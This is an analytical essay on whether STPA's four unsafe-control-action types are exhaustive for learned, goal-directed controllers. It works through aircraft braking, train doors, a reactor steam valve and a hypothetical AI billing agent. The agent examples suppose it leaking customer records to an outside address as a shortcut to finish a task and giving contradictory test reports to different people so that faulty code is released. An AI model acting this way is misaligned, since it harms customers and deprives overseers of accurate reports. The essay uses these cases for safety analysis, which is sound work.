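# Whether the four types of unsafe control action are exhaustive for goal-directed learned controllers

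## What are the four types of unsafe control action?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm, preferably before anyone builds it. Older methods such as fault tree analysis look for component failures and the events that follow them. STPA treats safety as a control problem. People, programs and organizations issue commands that change the state of an aircraft or a power plant, and a badly chosen command can cause an accident even when every part works as specified.

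NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in this way, although no component had failed. The lander's software had to switch off the descent engines at touchdown. When the legs unfolded during the descent, their vibration briefly set off the touchdown sensors. The software registered a landing and cut the engines about 40 meters above the surface.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) is a handbook that teaches STPA to practitioners. Civil aviation authorities have jointly evaluated the method in a project sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is one of several recent applications to advanced AI systems. STPA sorts unsafe commands into four types: the controller fails to give a needed command, gives one it should not, gives one at the wrong time, or continues one for the wrong length of time. Leveson and Thomas call these categories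 "provably complete". Their main worked example is an airliner's brakes, and it is not obvious that the claim also holds for an AI agent that learned its behavior and chooses actions for their expected results.

### The four steps

An analysis starts with losses, which are outcomes the stakeholders refuse to accept, such as deaths, a leaked secret or a failed mission. The analyst then uses the losses to derive hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. A nuclear plant's release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries the material toward a city is not, because the plant's designers can't control the wind. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard either, because nobody wants to prevent aircraft from flying.

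The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers and the processes they control. Control actions (the commands) run downward and feedback runs upward. In Leveson and Thomas's example, the flight crew can brake by hand or arm the brake system control unit (BSCU), a computer whose Autobrake function brakes automatically on landing or after a rejected takeoff. The analyst assumes that each controller has a control algorithm, which selects the commands, and a process model, which holds the controller's beliefs about the process. The method uses the word "belief" for software as well as people, so a variable that records "aircraft on the ground" counts as one. A command arrow in the diagram means only that the controller has some way to send the command, not that it will send the command when needed or that the receiver will obey.

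In the third step, the analyst asks when each control action could lead to a hazard. The answers are the unsafe control actions (UCAs), and each one converts directly into a constraint on the controller, such as "Autobrake must not brake during a normal takeoff". In the fourth step, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain why a UCA would occur or why a safe command would still end in a hazard.

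### One brake command, four ways to go wrong

A UCA is a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Withholding a command counts too. These four examples from Leveson and Thomas all concern Autobrake's Brake command:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Autobrake does not brake during the landing roll, although the crew has armed the unit | Too little deceleration on landing |
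| Provided | Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff | Deceleration after the speed at which the crew is committed to take off; too little acceleration |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Autobrake brakes more than a set number of seconds after touchdown | Too little deceleration on landing |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Too little deceleration on landing |

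A UCA does not have to lead to a hazard every time. If Autobrake brakes early in a takeoff, an alert crew may switch it off and carry on. The braking is still a UCA because STPA is a worst-case method. For the same reason, a backup such as manual braking does not remove a UCA from the list.

Leveson and Thomas also use the "provided" type for commands with unsafe parameters, such as a Brake command that is too weak for the landing or one that brakes the two sides unevenly and turns the aircraft. Whenever a command carries a parameter, the analyst has to consider amounts that are too small or too large and wrong directions. A brake command has only a few parameters, but for an email the analyst has to consider the entire text.

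The boundary between timing and duration depends on how the analyst models the command. If braking is one continuous command, releasing the brakes too soon is a duration error. If the unit sends separate Start Brake and Stop Brake commands, neither has a meaningful duration, and the same error is a timing error because the Stop Brake command comes too early. The analysis covers the error in both cases, but under different types.

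### How to write a UCA

A full UCA statement has five parts. In "BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command during a normal takeoff [H-4.3]", the source is Autobrake, the type is "provides", the control action is the Brake command, the context is a normal takeoff, and the code in brackets links the statement to a hazard on the analyst's list. Braking is the unit's purpose, so the analyst needs the context to judge whether the command is unsafe. Leveson and Thomas add that engineers would never have included a command in the design if it were unsafe in every context.

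The context has to be the true state of the system. Leveson and Thomas give an incorrect example of a UCA, in which Autobrake brakes when it wrongly believes that the aircraft is landing. The belief is a cause of the UCA, and causes belong to step four. Although they do not spell this out, the rule also keeps the UCA from being too narrow. A UCA that mentioned the false belief would miss a controller that correctly registers the takeoff and brakes anyway, whether because of a programming error or because braking serves some other objective. The context "during a normal takeoff" covers braking with or without the false belief.

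### Why a UCA occurs, and how a safe command can still fail

Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might issue a UCA:

- The controller fails physically. Autobrake loses power during the landing roll, and the Brake command never comes.
- The control algorithm is flawed. Its design may be wrong, its implementation may depart from the design, or it may have suited conditions that have since changed. A human crew can have the same problem: the pilots leave a faulty brake unit on because their procedures never told them to switch it off after a fault warning.
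- Another controller sends an unsafe command, and this one acts on it.
- The process model is wrong. Wheel-speed readings can drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid function is working, so the unit registers a stopped aircraft and does not brake.

Engineers also need to explain why a process model is wrong, because they cannot fix bad feedback without knowing its source. A unit may still register "in flight" after touchdown because the wheels are hydroplaning on a wet runway, a filter is delaying the speed signal, or an attacker is faking the reading.

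Thomas (2025) has since reworked this step in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*. The newer procedure separates cases in which the controller receives misleading feedback from cases in which an input shows the context correctly and the controller issues the UCA anyway. In the second kind of case, the analyst asks why the controller would make such a decision, and one of the listed answers is its responsibilities, such as the end states it is supposed to bring about. According to Thomas, responsibilities may be fixed in the design, selected from outside while the system runs, or developed and changed by the controller itself. STPA therefore includes a controller's goals among the causes of a UCA, while the four types classify only the command, regardless of its cause.

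The other kind of loss scenario involves no UCA. For example, Autobrake may send the Brake command at the right moment, but hydraulic pressure is low, a wiring error keeps the command from reaching the actuator, or the brakes engage and the wheels slide on water. A failed valve can also engage the brakes without a command from any controller. Even a complete set of UCA types would therefore leave out hazards that arise without an unsafe command.

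### Goal-directed learned controllers

If Autobrake brakes at the wrong moment, an analyst can look for the reason in the specification and code its engineers wrote. A learned controller gives the analyst much less to read. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts a neural network to increase the expected total of future rewards. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) trained a drone controller this way for 20 million time steps and adapted STPA to it. They found that the standard procedure fits badly. The decision logic is spread across the network, so it is hard to isolate what produced a given command. The reward function defines the objectives, including safety, only implicitly. Individual control actions may also have no specification, and they suggest that "Unsafe Agent Actions" might be a better term than UCA.

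Step three doesn't require access to the controller's internals. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, analyzed flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft in which neural networks commanded roll rate, throttle and vertical acceleration. They treated the networks as a black box that "could do anything at any time". An analyst can still ask which commands would be hazardous in which states, because the answer depends on the aircraft. Step four is harder without that access, because "the control algorithm selected it" explains little when nobody can read the algorithm.

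It is less obvious what "goal-directed" adds, because every controller has a goal in some sense. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) gives four conditions for controlling a process: a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of it and a way to observe it. A thermostat meets the first. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) has a stricter notion. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose a mechanic crossed two wires, so that the Brake command opened the throttle. Autobrake would keep sending that command at every landing. If a controller that selects commands because they slow the aircraft had a chance to learn about the change, it would stop sending the command and look for another.

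Some designs make the selection explicit. The goal-directed controller in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) proposes candidate actions, uses an internal world model to predict the outcome of each, and scores each outcome from 0 to 10 by how well it satisfies the goal. Many learned controllers have no such separate parts, so analysts have to infer goal-directedness from the controller's behavior.

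A goal-directed learned controller is one whose behavior comes from training and which selects actions for their effect on an outcome. It is difficult to determine which outcome that is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems. In its experiments, a language model steered through a small grid toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When the door was removed, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. Somebody who knew only the assigned goal would not have predicted those detours, so for a hazard analyst the task in the instructions is an uncertain guide to what the controller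 will pursue.

### A software agent as a controller

A language-model agent, for example, helps maintain a company's billing program. It may read files, run tests, request permissions and send messages. These four control actions are its designed action set, the actions the analyst has listed for it. A developer is above it in the control structure and assigns tasks and grants or refuses permissions. The files, test servers and message system are below it. Its feedback is file contents, test results and replies. The company wants to avoid leaks of customer data and interruptions of billing, so the analyst lists three hazards: outsiders can read customer records, faulty code is in live use, and the servers are too busy to take payments.

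All four types apply to this agent much as they do to Autobrake:

- The agent does not send a warning when the tests reveal that the next release will charge customers twice.
- It sends a message containing customer records to an outside address.
- It runs the tests only after the release has gone live.
- It keeps a load test running into the hours when customers pay their bills.

The duration type has no use for a message, which is over once it has gone out.

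The leaked records also show why the context must be the true state. The agent may have mistaken the outside address for a colleague's, which is a flaw in its process model. Or it may have represented the address correctly and sent the records because that was the quickest way to close the task. The UCA is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A directory of approved addresses would help if the agent had mistaken the address, but might do nothing if it was taking a shortcut.

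### Exhaustive types and a complete list

The four types are exhaustive if every UCA, including those that nobody has thought of, falls under at least one of them. Even if they are exhaustive, an analysis that uses them may not yield a complete list of the UCAs that the system can produce, because an analyst can know that every UCA falls under one of the types and still fail to identify some of them.

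Leveson and Thomas claim only that the set of types is complete, and they label their own brake table a partial example. They also note that a type may contain no UCA, one, or several, so an entry in every column doesn't show that the analysis is complete. Context tables, which list a combination of conditions in each row, make the search for UCAs more systematic, but someone still has to choose the conditions.

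The list of hazards can also have gaps. If an analyst finds an important UCA that matches no listed hazard, Leveson and Thomas advise checking whether a hazard is missing. Suppose the billing agent writes to a customer and promises a refund that the company does not owe. None of the three hazards covers this, so the analysis omits the message until the analyst adds a hazard about commitments the company cannot keep. The message then fits easily under "provided".

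## What does the claim of completeness say, and can it be proved?

Leveson and Thomas make the claim in the handbook's answers to common questions about UCAs. Asked whether analysts need another category, they reply that the four are "provably complete—there is no other category of unsafe control action". They then discuss subcategories without giving or citing a proof. This is consistent with the rest of the handbook, which, according to its preface, leaves out theory and references because it was written for people who want to use the method.

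The claim would still hold if some UCAs fell under two types at once.

### The search for a published proof

Thomas (2012) put STPA into mathematical form in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, describing each hazardous control action (the older name for a UCA) by its controller, type, command and context. Thomas included the possible types in the definition without deriving them, and introduced the four types as an "observation" on which STPA's underlying theory of accidents rests.

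One slide in Thomas (2024), *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, lists "mathematical proofs for properties like scenario coverage" among the things that a formal structure can make possible. Those proofs would concern the loss scenarios of step four, not the types of UCA. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, goes through the four steps of STPA without listing the types or arguing that they are complete. Leveson adds that international standards for STPA now exist, so a proof may exist in those standards or in teaching material.

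Researchers outside MIT have used the word "complete" to describe the list of UCAs, while Leveson and Thomas's claim is about the types. *FASR* (2026) presents a tool for the "complete identification" of UCAs, which it finds as undesirable deviations in a controller's actions. According to the project page from Carnegie Mellon's SoDA group, *Formalization and Automation of STPA with Robustness (FASR)* (2025), users model the critical portions of their system, and the tool translates the model into TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave over time, and analyzes it. The results are therefore complete only relative to the model. If an engineer leaves crosswind out of the model, none of the UCAs the tool finds will involve crosswind. An older formal framework, *FSTPA-I* (2013), promises results that are "more complete" than those of an informal analysis.

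### How the list changed

The first of the four types used to be broader. In Thomas's 2012 work, and in Thomas (2013), an MIT dissertation with the same title, it reads "A control action required for safety is not provided or is not followed". Under that wording, a Brake command could count as hazardous if Autobrake sent it at the right moment but the brakes did not respond. The handbook's first type covers only commands that are not provided. Commands that are not followed now belong to step four, where Thomas's 2024 slides give them their own part. The dissertation covers them both in the first type and in a section of its causal scenarios.

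The move takes nothing away from the analysis, since analysts still look for these cases in step four. It also makes the types easier to reason about, because all four now describe only what a controller does, not what happens to its command afterwards.

Another change is harder to reconcile with completeness. According to a footnote in Thomas's dissertation, early applications of STPA did not include "applied too long". Thomas and Leveson added it in 2011, after a systematic procedure for combining commands with conditions revealed hazardous control actions that earlier analyses had missed.

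So the list had a gap seven years before the handbook called it provably complete, though arguably not a logical one. If Autobrake is still braking when the crew needs to taxi off the runway, it is providing the Brake command in a context where it should not. Analysts could have classified such UCAs under "provided", which was already on the list, but they had not thought to look for them.

### Two types underneath the four

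Thomas's formal version has only two types, Provided and Not Provided. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) also treats these two as basic and uses the timing and duration types to specify when sending or withholding a command leads to a hazard.

Any timing error can be restated as one of the two basic types if the context is described precisely enough. In one of the dissertation's examples, a space station's robotic arm captures a vehicle "too early", which Thomas restates as capturing the vehicle while its thrusters are on. In another, a pilot begins a passing maneuver too late after receiving clearance, which he restates as beginning the maneuver after the clearance has expired. The new versions are also more useful, because an engineer can design a check for running thrusters but can do little with "not too early".

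Some late commands are easier to describe as missing ones. Suppose a train stops because of a fire and the door controller opens the doors a minute later. For most of that minute, passengers needed to get out and the controller did not provide the Open command, so the UCA is "not provided", in a context that includes the time since the train stopped. A command is out of order when the controller provides it before some other step has happened.

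Duration works the same way if stopping is a separate command, as with Stop Brake. The dissertation's door controller has one command to stop opening the doors and another to stop closing them, and in a given context it either provides each command or does not.

Some techniques treat "too late" and "too early" as special cases of broader categories. Thomas kept timing explicit because, in the experience of Thomas and colleagues, analysts often consider more kinds of hazardous control, and identify more causes of accidents, when the timing classes are separate. This causes some duplication. In the dissertation's table for the train doors, the timing column contains a command to open the doors before the train has stopped. According to a note beside it, this is the same as opening them while the train is in motion, which the "provided" column already contains.

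### A reconstructed proof

The proof below is a reconstruction, and Leveson and Thomas may have had a different one in mind. Perhaps they meant only that a controller either gives a command or doesn't. That distinction is enough to classify any UCA an analyst has already found, but it doesn't show that every route to a hazard contains a UCA, which needs its own argument.

Time runs in steps. At each step the controller moves first, issuing one action from a fixed set or none, and then the environment moves. The environment is everything apart from the controller, including the weather, the hardware and other people, and it may do anything the analyst considers possible. A history is the record of all moves so far.

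A history is *recoverable* if the controller still has some way to choose its later actions that avoids every hazard, whatever the environment does. A history that has reached a hazard is not recoverable. In symbols, let *A* be the set of actions and *R* the set of recoverable histories in which it is the controller's turn. Then *R* is the largest set of hazard-free histories with this property:

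for every *h* in *R*, there is an *a* in *A* ∪ {none} such that, for every possible environment move *e*, the history *hae* is in *R*.

The claim to prove is that in every run that starts recoverable and ends in a hazard, the controller makes the run unrecoverable at some step, either by issuing an action or by not issuing one.

1. The run is recoverable at the start and unrecoverable at the end, so there is a first move after which it is no longer recoverable.
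2. The environment did not make that move. Just before it, the history was recoverable, so the controller had a plan that worked against every possible environment move. Whatever the environment did next, the rest of that plan would still work, and the history would still be recoverable.
3. The controller therefore made the move. It either issued an action from the set or issued none.

Every unsafe control action falls under "provided" if the controller issued an action and "not provided" if it didn't. The handbook's four types include these two, so they are also exhaustive, though adding types can create overlaps.

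In an example with invented numbers, an aircraft touches down with 1,500 meters of runway left and rolls 70 meters each second. On the wettest runway the analyst considers possible, it needs 1,200 meters to stop. Autobrake does not brake. After four seconds, 1,220 meters are left, which is still enough. After the fifth second, only 1,150 meters are left, and Autobrake can no longer stop the aircraft in time on a runway that wet. The UCA is the command that Autobrake withheld in the fifth second. If it finally brakes in the eighth second, an analyst will probably write "too late" in the table, but by then the landing has been unrecoverable for three seconds.

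An unrecoverable run can become recoverable again when conditions turn out better than the worst case. For example, the runway may be dry, and the aircraft may stop with room to spare. This agrees with the handbook, where a UCA does not have to lead to a hazard every time. If the run later reaches a hazard, the same argument shows that the controller must have made it unrecoverable again.

Labeling is slightly more complicated for an agent that can do only one thing at a time. Suppose the billing agent reads another file at the last moment when it could have warned about double charges. It did issue an action, but an analyst would record the missing warning, not the reading. Both descriptions fit the same step, and each falls under one of the four types.

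The proof also depends on reading "provided" one step at a time. If "not provided" instead means "never provided", a late Brake command was provided, and braking was not itself wrong, so an analyst needs the timing and duration types. A needed command may never come, come at the wrong time, or come on time but last for the wrong length of time. A command may also come when it should not. The remaining case is a needed command that starts and ends correctly but is wrong in some other way, such as a Brake command that is too weak. Leveson and Thomas put this case under "provided", so the four types are exhaustive on this reading too, but only because "provided" covers whatever the other three types leave out.

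### What the proof assumes

The argument has five premises, and each of them can fail.

The claim of completeness assumes that there is one controller and that everyone else is part of the environment. If there are several controllers, their commands may combine to cause a hazard that none of them could have prevented alone.

The action set is fixed. If the controller does something outside it, step 3 of the proof wrongly describes the controller as issuing no action.

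The hazards are fixed as well, because "recoverable" is undefined until someone lists what the controller must avoid. For example, after the billing agent mistakenly promises a refund, the history may still count as recoverable until the analyst adds a hazard that covers the promise.

The context of a UCA may include the whole history. Leveson and Thomas allow nearly as much, since their contexts can mention previous actions, controller states and parameters along with the state of the process. A narrower context would not be enough, because two histories can lead to the same speed and runway but differ in what the controller may safely do next.

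Finally, the run has to start in a recoverable state, which depends on how bad the environment can be. If brake pressure and every backup may disappear at any moment, no landing is recoverable even at touchdown, and the proof does not apply. Step four covers many of these cases as hazards that arise without a UCA. Thomas's 2012 work also includes a check for contexts where giving a command and withholding it both lead to a hazard. For instance, if there is a fire on a moving train, passengers may die whether the doors are opened or kept closed. Thomas treats such a conflict as a flaw in the design or the requirements. One suggested remedy is to let passengers walk to the next car, so that the doors can safely stay closed.

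None of the premises concerns how the controller chooses its actions. The controller may follow a rule that an engineer wrote, or it may be a neural network pursuing an outcome that nobody intended. It also doesn't need to know the system's state, because the context of a UCA is the true state. Training and goal-directedness can therefore undermine the proof only by making one of the five premises false.

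### Candidates for a fifth type

A good way to test the claim is to look for a UCA that seems to fit none of the four types. Four candidates come up naturally:

| Candidate | Example | Type | What the analyst has to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | Autobrake brakes too weakly during the landing roll | Provided | The level of braking |
| Wrong direction | Autobrake brakes one side harder and turns the aircraft | Provided | The level on each side |
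| Wrong recipient | The billing agent sends customer records to an outside address | Provided | The destination |
| Repeated too often | The billing agent sends a customer the same payment reminder for the fortieth time | Provided | The earlier reminders |

All four go under "provided". The first two are parameter errors, which the handbook lists as subcategories of "provided", alongside commands that are never safe in a given context. A wrong recipient fits these subcategories poorly, because an email address is neither too large nor in the wrong direction. An analyst could write the address into the context and treat the message as never safe in that context. Alternatively, as Thomas suggests in the dissertation, the analyst could add a destination to the UCA statement when a controller can issue the same command to several entities. Leveson and Thomas call the four types complete but make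 no such claim for the subcategories.

*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), which has a language model carry out STPA reasoning, gives the wrong amount its own type. Its four types differ from the handbook's: not provided when needed, wrongly provided when not needed, incorrect magnitude and incorrect timing. It has no type for duration, so a brake released too soon would presumably count as not provided when needed, or as incorrect timing. Both lists can be exhaustive because each contains some version of "provided" and "not provided", and the remaining types are a matter of convenience.

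The proof needs the premise about history to cover the repeated reminder. No single reminder is dangerous, and the fortieth may have the same text as the first. Suppose the company's mail provider blocks any sender after forty identical messages, and the company then can't warn its customers about a faulty release. Under the proof, the fortieth reminder is the UCA, since the history was recoverable until then. That classification is correct but makes a poor safety constraint. An engineer would limit how many reminders the agent may send in a day, and the type "provided" doesn't suggest such a limit.

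### Comparison with other failure classifications

In dependability research, which covers the design of fault-tolerant computers, a common scheme sorts failures into four classes. An omission is an expected output that never comes. A commission is an output that should not have come. A timing failure is an output that comes too early or too late, and a value failure is an output with the wrong content.

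The failure classes used in dependability research overlap largely with STPA's types. Thomas equates omission with "not provided" and commission with "provided incorrectly". Both schemes include timing. Dependability research gives wrong content its own class, while STPA puts it under "provided". Only STPA has a separate type for duration, and a dependability engineer would usually treat a signal that ends too soon as a timing failure.

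The two schemes differ more in what they count as an error. In dependability research, a failure is a departure from the service a component should deliver, which engineers usually judge against a specification. A UCA is a command that leads to a hazard, whether or not it violates a specification. The Mars Polar Lander's software requirements did not mention the false touchdown signals, so the software may not have failed by that standard, but its command to shut down the engines was clearly a UCA.

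Other methods also start from deviations. Leveson describes HAZOP, a hazard analysis method common in the process industry, as covering deviations as well as failures, and *FASR* defines UCAs as undesirable deviations. A deviation is defined relative to a correct action, but Senczyszyn and colleagues noted that a learned controller's individual actions may have no specification, so an engineer could not always tell whether the drone controller in their experiment had omitted a command. The engineer could still ask whether the drone would hit something without that command. On this point, STPA's types suit learned controllers better than classes that require a correct output for comparison.

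Dependability researchers also study Byzantine faults, which look different to different observers. A faulty sensor may report a safe altitude to one computer and a dangerous one to another. Each value is plausible, and the problem is that they disagree. Suppose the billing agent tells the developer that the tests failed and tells the release manager that they passed. Neither recipient sees anything odd, so the developer starts on a repair while the release manager releases the faulty code.

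STPA can classify this case if the analyst treats the two reports as separate control actions. Reporting a pass to the release manager when the tests have failed is then a UCA of the "provided" type. An analyst whose control structure has only a single arrow labeled "reports test results" could easily miss this UCA, even though the type that covers it exists.

A different kind of Byzantine fault begins after the command leaves the controller. A brake unit may send one signal at a marginal voltage, which the left actuator detects as "brake" and the right actuator does not detect at all. If the voltage is marginal because of a worn connector, the controller issued the correct command and there is no UCA. This case belongs in step four, with the commands that the controlled process does not follow.

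### Is an exhaustive list of any use?

A skeptic can accept the proof but find it uninformative. Everything either happens or does not happen, so "provided or not provided" would be exhaustive for any controller in any system, and no accident could count against it. An analyst learns nothing about the billing agent from being told that each of its UCAs is something it either does or fails to do.

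The skeptic's objection is largely right about the sorting of UCAs. It applies less well to the other half of the proof, which says that a run with a recoverable start cannot reach a hazard without a UCA. That claim could be false, and it is false if the controller can take actions the analyst has not listed. But the skeptic is correct that the names of the four types contain no information about any particular system.

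Defenders of the four types can reply that the types are useful as questions. An engineer who only looks at the control structure and imagines accidents will tend to think of the obvious one, in which Autobrake doesn't brake. The table also makes the engineer ask what happens if Autobrake brakes when it shouldn't, brakes late, or lets go early. In advice for STPA users published by the Japanese industry association JASA, 向山 (2025) argues that analysts who look for hazardous scenarios directly in the control structure diagram might search one-sidedly or leave large gaps. In 向山's view, filling in a template of controller, command, type and situation is fairly mechanical, so it secures some degree of objectivity and coverage.

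The evidence for this reply comes mostly from practitioners' experience. Thomas says that explicit timing classes help analysts find more, but gives no figures. A proper test would give one group of analysts two types and another group four, and count the UCAs each group found. Comparisons of STPA with other methods cannot settle this, because they test the whole method at once. Leveson adds that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist, and that the published ones often compare HAZOP experts with teams that have little STPA experience.

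The addition of "applied too long" in 2011 supports both sides. Analysts had overlooked a whole group of UCAs that "provided" already covered, so having an exhaustive list was not enough to find them. A separate entry for duration might have helped. But the analysts found the missing UCAs by going through combinations of commands and conditions, and the new wording came afterwards. In the dissertation, Thomas calls the identification of hazardous control actions up to then "ad-hoc" because analysts had only the four types to guide them.

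Test engineers at Boeing had a similar experience with the handbook's version. *Unsafe Control Actions in the Time Domain* (Wijayratne, 2024) describes how they applied STPA to flight tests of new hardware. The engineers saw the value of the method and worked smoothly through the losses, hazards and control structure. But developing the UCAs "felt grueling" every time, and they turned to timing diagrams to picture the possibilities.

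How much the types help also depends on the command. For Autobrake, an engineer can answer "When would braking be hazardous?" in an afternoon. For the billing agent's messages, the equivalent question covers every possible text and recipient, and everything that has happened before. Almost every UCA will be in the "provided" column, and the column's name won't help the analyst find them.

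## How do context tables generate unsafe control actions, and what do they miss?

The control structure already shows the controllers and their commands, so the context is usually the hardest part of a UCA to find. Thomas introduced context tables because analysts who searched for hazardous contexts without a procedure could easily overlook some. An analyst who writes "the operator opens the doors while the train is moving" may never consider a stopped train, or where it has stopped. Thomas splits the context into variables, such as motion and position, and goes through their values.

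### From hazards to rows

In the dissertation, a hazardous control action has four elements:

(*SC*, *T*, *CA*, *Co*)

*SC* is the source controller, *T* the type, *CA* the control action and *Co* the context. The type is either "provided" or "not provided", because a precise context can express timing and duration. The context combines conditions, each of which gives one variable one value, such as "train motion: stopped". Together, the four elements must be able to cause a hazard on the analyst's list.

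An analyst builds a table as follows:

1. Choose a controller and one of its control actions.
2. Use the hazards to find the variables that affect whether the command is safe.
3. Give each variable a set of values that covers every possibility.
4. Combine the values in every possible way, with one row for each combination.
5. For each row, ask whether giving the command would lead to a hazard, whether giving it too early or too late would, and whether withholding it would.
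6. Strike out the harmless rows. The remaining ones are the UCAs.

A program can do step 4 long before a detailed design exists. Step 5 normally needs engineers, because a program would need a complete and accurate model of how the system behaves to judge the rows.

For step 2, Thomas suggests working down from the hazards in levels. One example is a proton therapy machine, which treats tumors with a beam. The hazard is that the beam hits a prohibited area of the patient, so the first two variables are the area about to be irradiated and the prohibited areas. The area about to be irradiated depends on the patient's position and the beam's target. The patient's position depends on where the table is and how the patient is lying on it. At each level, an engineer can check whether the lower variables fully determine the one above.

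Analysts can also use the finished table to check the controller's design. A controller can't avoid a hazardous context it can't recognize, so its process model must include at least the variables that appear in the hazardous rows.

### The train doors

Thomas's main example is a program that controls a train's doors. There are three hazards: the doors close on a person in the doorway, the doors open when the train is moving or not in a station, and people can't get out during an emergency. These hazards lead to four variables with two values each, which make 16 contexts. The table below combines Thomas's separate tables for giving and withholding the Open command. "Any" means that the value doesn't matter.

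| Train | Emergency | Position | Person in doorway | Hazardous if provided? | Hazardous if not provided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Any | Any | Yes | No |
| Moving | Yes | Any | Any | Yes | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Any | Any | No, unless late | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Away from platform | Any | Yes | No |
| Stopped | No | At platform | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | At platform | No | No | No |

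Thomas gets six UCAs from these judgments. Three are about opening the doors when they should stay shut, two are about failing to open them, and one is about opening them too late in an emergency.

Several of the judgments depend on assumptions. Thomas assumes that if a person is caught in the doors away from a platform, it is safer to keep the doors closed and alert the crew, so that the person doesn't fall out. The last row is harmless only because the list of hazards doesn't include inconvenience. If the analyst added "passengers miss their stop" to the list, failing to open the doors at a platform would become a UCA even though the train was the same.

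### From judgments to requirements

Thomas turns the two right-hand columns into functions. *HP*(*H*, *SC*, *CA*, *Co*) is true if hazard *H* results when controller *SC* provides command *CA* in context *Co*. *HNP*(*H*, *SC*, *CA*, *Co*) is true if the hazard results when the controller does not provide it. A third function, *R*(*SC*, *CA*, *Co*), is the specification that engineers want to generate. It is true in the contexts where the controller has to give the command. Two rules connect them, for every hazard, controller, command and context:

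- *HP*(*H*, *SC*, *CA*, *Co*) ⇒ not *R*(*SC*, *CA*, *Co*)
- *HNP*(*H*, *SC*, *CA*, *Co*) ⇒ *R*(*SC*, *CA*, *Co*)

If giving the command is hazardous, the controller must not give it. If withholding the command is hazardous, the controller must give it. No specification can satisfy both rules in a context where both are hazardous, so Thomas adds a check that has to hold for every pair of hazards *H*₁ and *H*₂:

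- *HP*(*H*₁, *SC*, *CA*, *Co*) ⇒ not *HNP*(*H*₂, *SC*, *CA*, *Co*)

When the check fails because the same hazard follows either way, Thomas calls the failure a fundamental design flaw. When the hazards differ, two safety goals conflict. A program can find these contexts. It could also pick the lesser hazard if someone had ranked the hazards, but Thomas thinks engineers should usually change the design instead.

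In some contexts, such as the last row of the door table, neither function is true, so safety doesn't determine whether to give the command. Thomas covers these contexts with a parallel function for commands that the system needs to do its job, such as opening the doors at a platform. Comparing this function with *HP* reveals contexts in which the job requires a command that is hazardous to provide. These contexts deserve extra attention if the controller is goal-directed, because it can reach its goal there only through a UCA.

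The check depends on the hazard judgments entered in the table. In the dissertation's table, keeping the doors shut on a moving train is marked as harmless whether or not there is an emergency, so the check finds no conflict. *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides by Thomas on the same method, marks both opening and not opening the doors as hazardous on a moving train in an emergency, so the check flags a conflict. The dissertation's judgment is reasonable if passengers can escape to the next car, but a reader who sees only "any" in the emergency column can't tell that the judgment depends on this.

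### A steam valve in a nuclear plant

Thomas also applied the method to the main steam isolation valve in a pressurized-water reactor. The reactor's steam generator transfers heat from the radioactive coolant to clean water, and steam from that water drives the turbine. The valve is on the steam line and normally stays open. Operators or automatic systems need to close it if a tube in the steam generator ruptures, the feedwater pipe leaks or the steam line leaks. Closing it also reduces the reactor's cooling, so other systems have to compensate.

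That gives four variables: the three kinds of damage, and whether the other cooling systems are adequate. With two values each, they produce 16 rows, which fall into four groups:

| Rupture or leak | Other cooling | Rows | Closing hazardous? | Not closing hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adequate | 1 | Yes: needless shutdown | No |
| At least one | Adequate | 7 | No, unless badly timed | Yes |
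| None | Inadequate | 1 | Yes: shutdown and overheating | No |
| At least one | Inadequate | 7 | Yes | Yes |

In the last seven rows, no choice is safe. With the valve open, the plant may release radioactive material or lose the water in the steam generator, and with it closed, the reactor may overheat. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas found that previous safety analyses of the valve may not have covered these contexts.

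The group settled on provisional answers. If a steam generator tube has ruptured and there is no other leak, it may be best to leave the valve open and accept the contamination in return for cooling. In the other six rows, it may be best to close it. Existing valve controllers do not account for the state of the other cooling systems and may close the valve during any rupture, including in the first case, where it may be best left open. Thomas wanted experts to review these answers before anyone relied on them.

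This is good evidence that a table can help analysts find questions that experts have missed. But it is a single case study, and nobody gave the same problem to a second team without a table. The finding also depended on somebody including the other cooling systems as a variable.

### How quickly the tables grow

The number of rows in a context table is the product of the number of values each variable can take. Four variables with two values each give 16 rows, but ten variables with three values each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, for a single control action. An engineer who spent one minute on each row would need about six months of full-time work.

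Context tables can grow large even for a system as simple as train doors. In the slides, Thomas adds the door's position (open, closed, partially open or unknown) and gives every variable the extra value "unknown", which makes 324 combinations for each command. "Unknown" is useful for designing a controller that has to cope with a failed sensor, but it describes the process model. Under the handbook's rule, a context must be the true state, and the train is either moving or not, so "unknown" belongs with the causes in step four.

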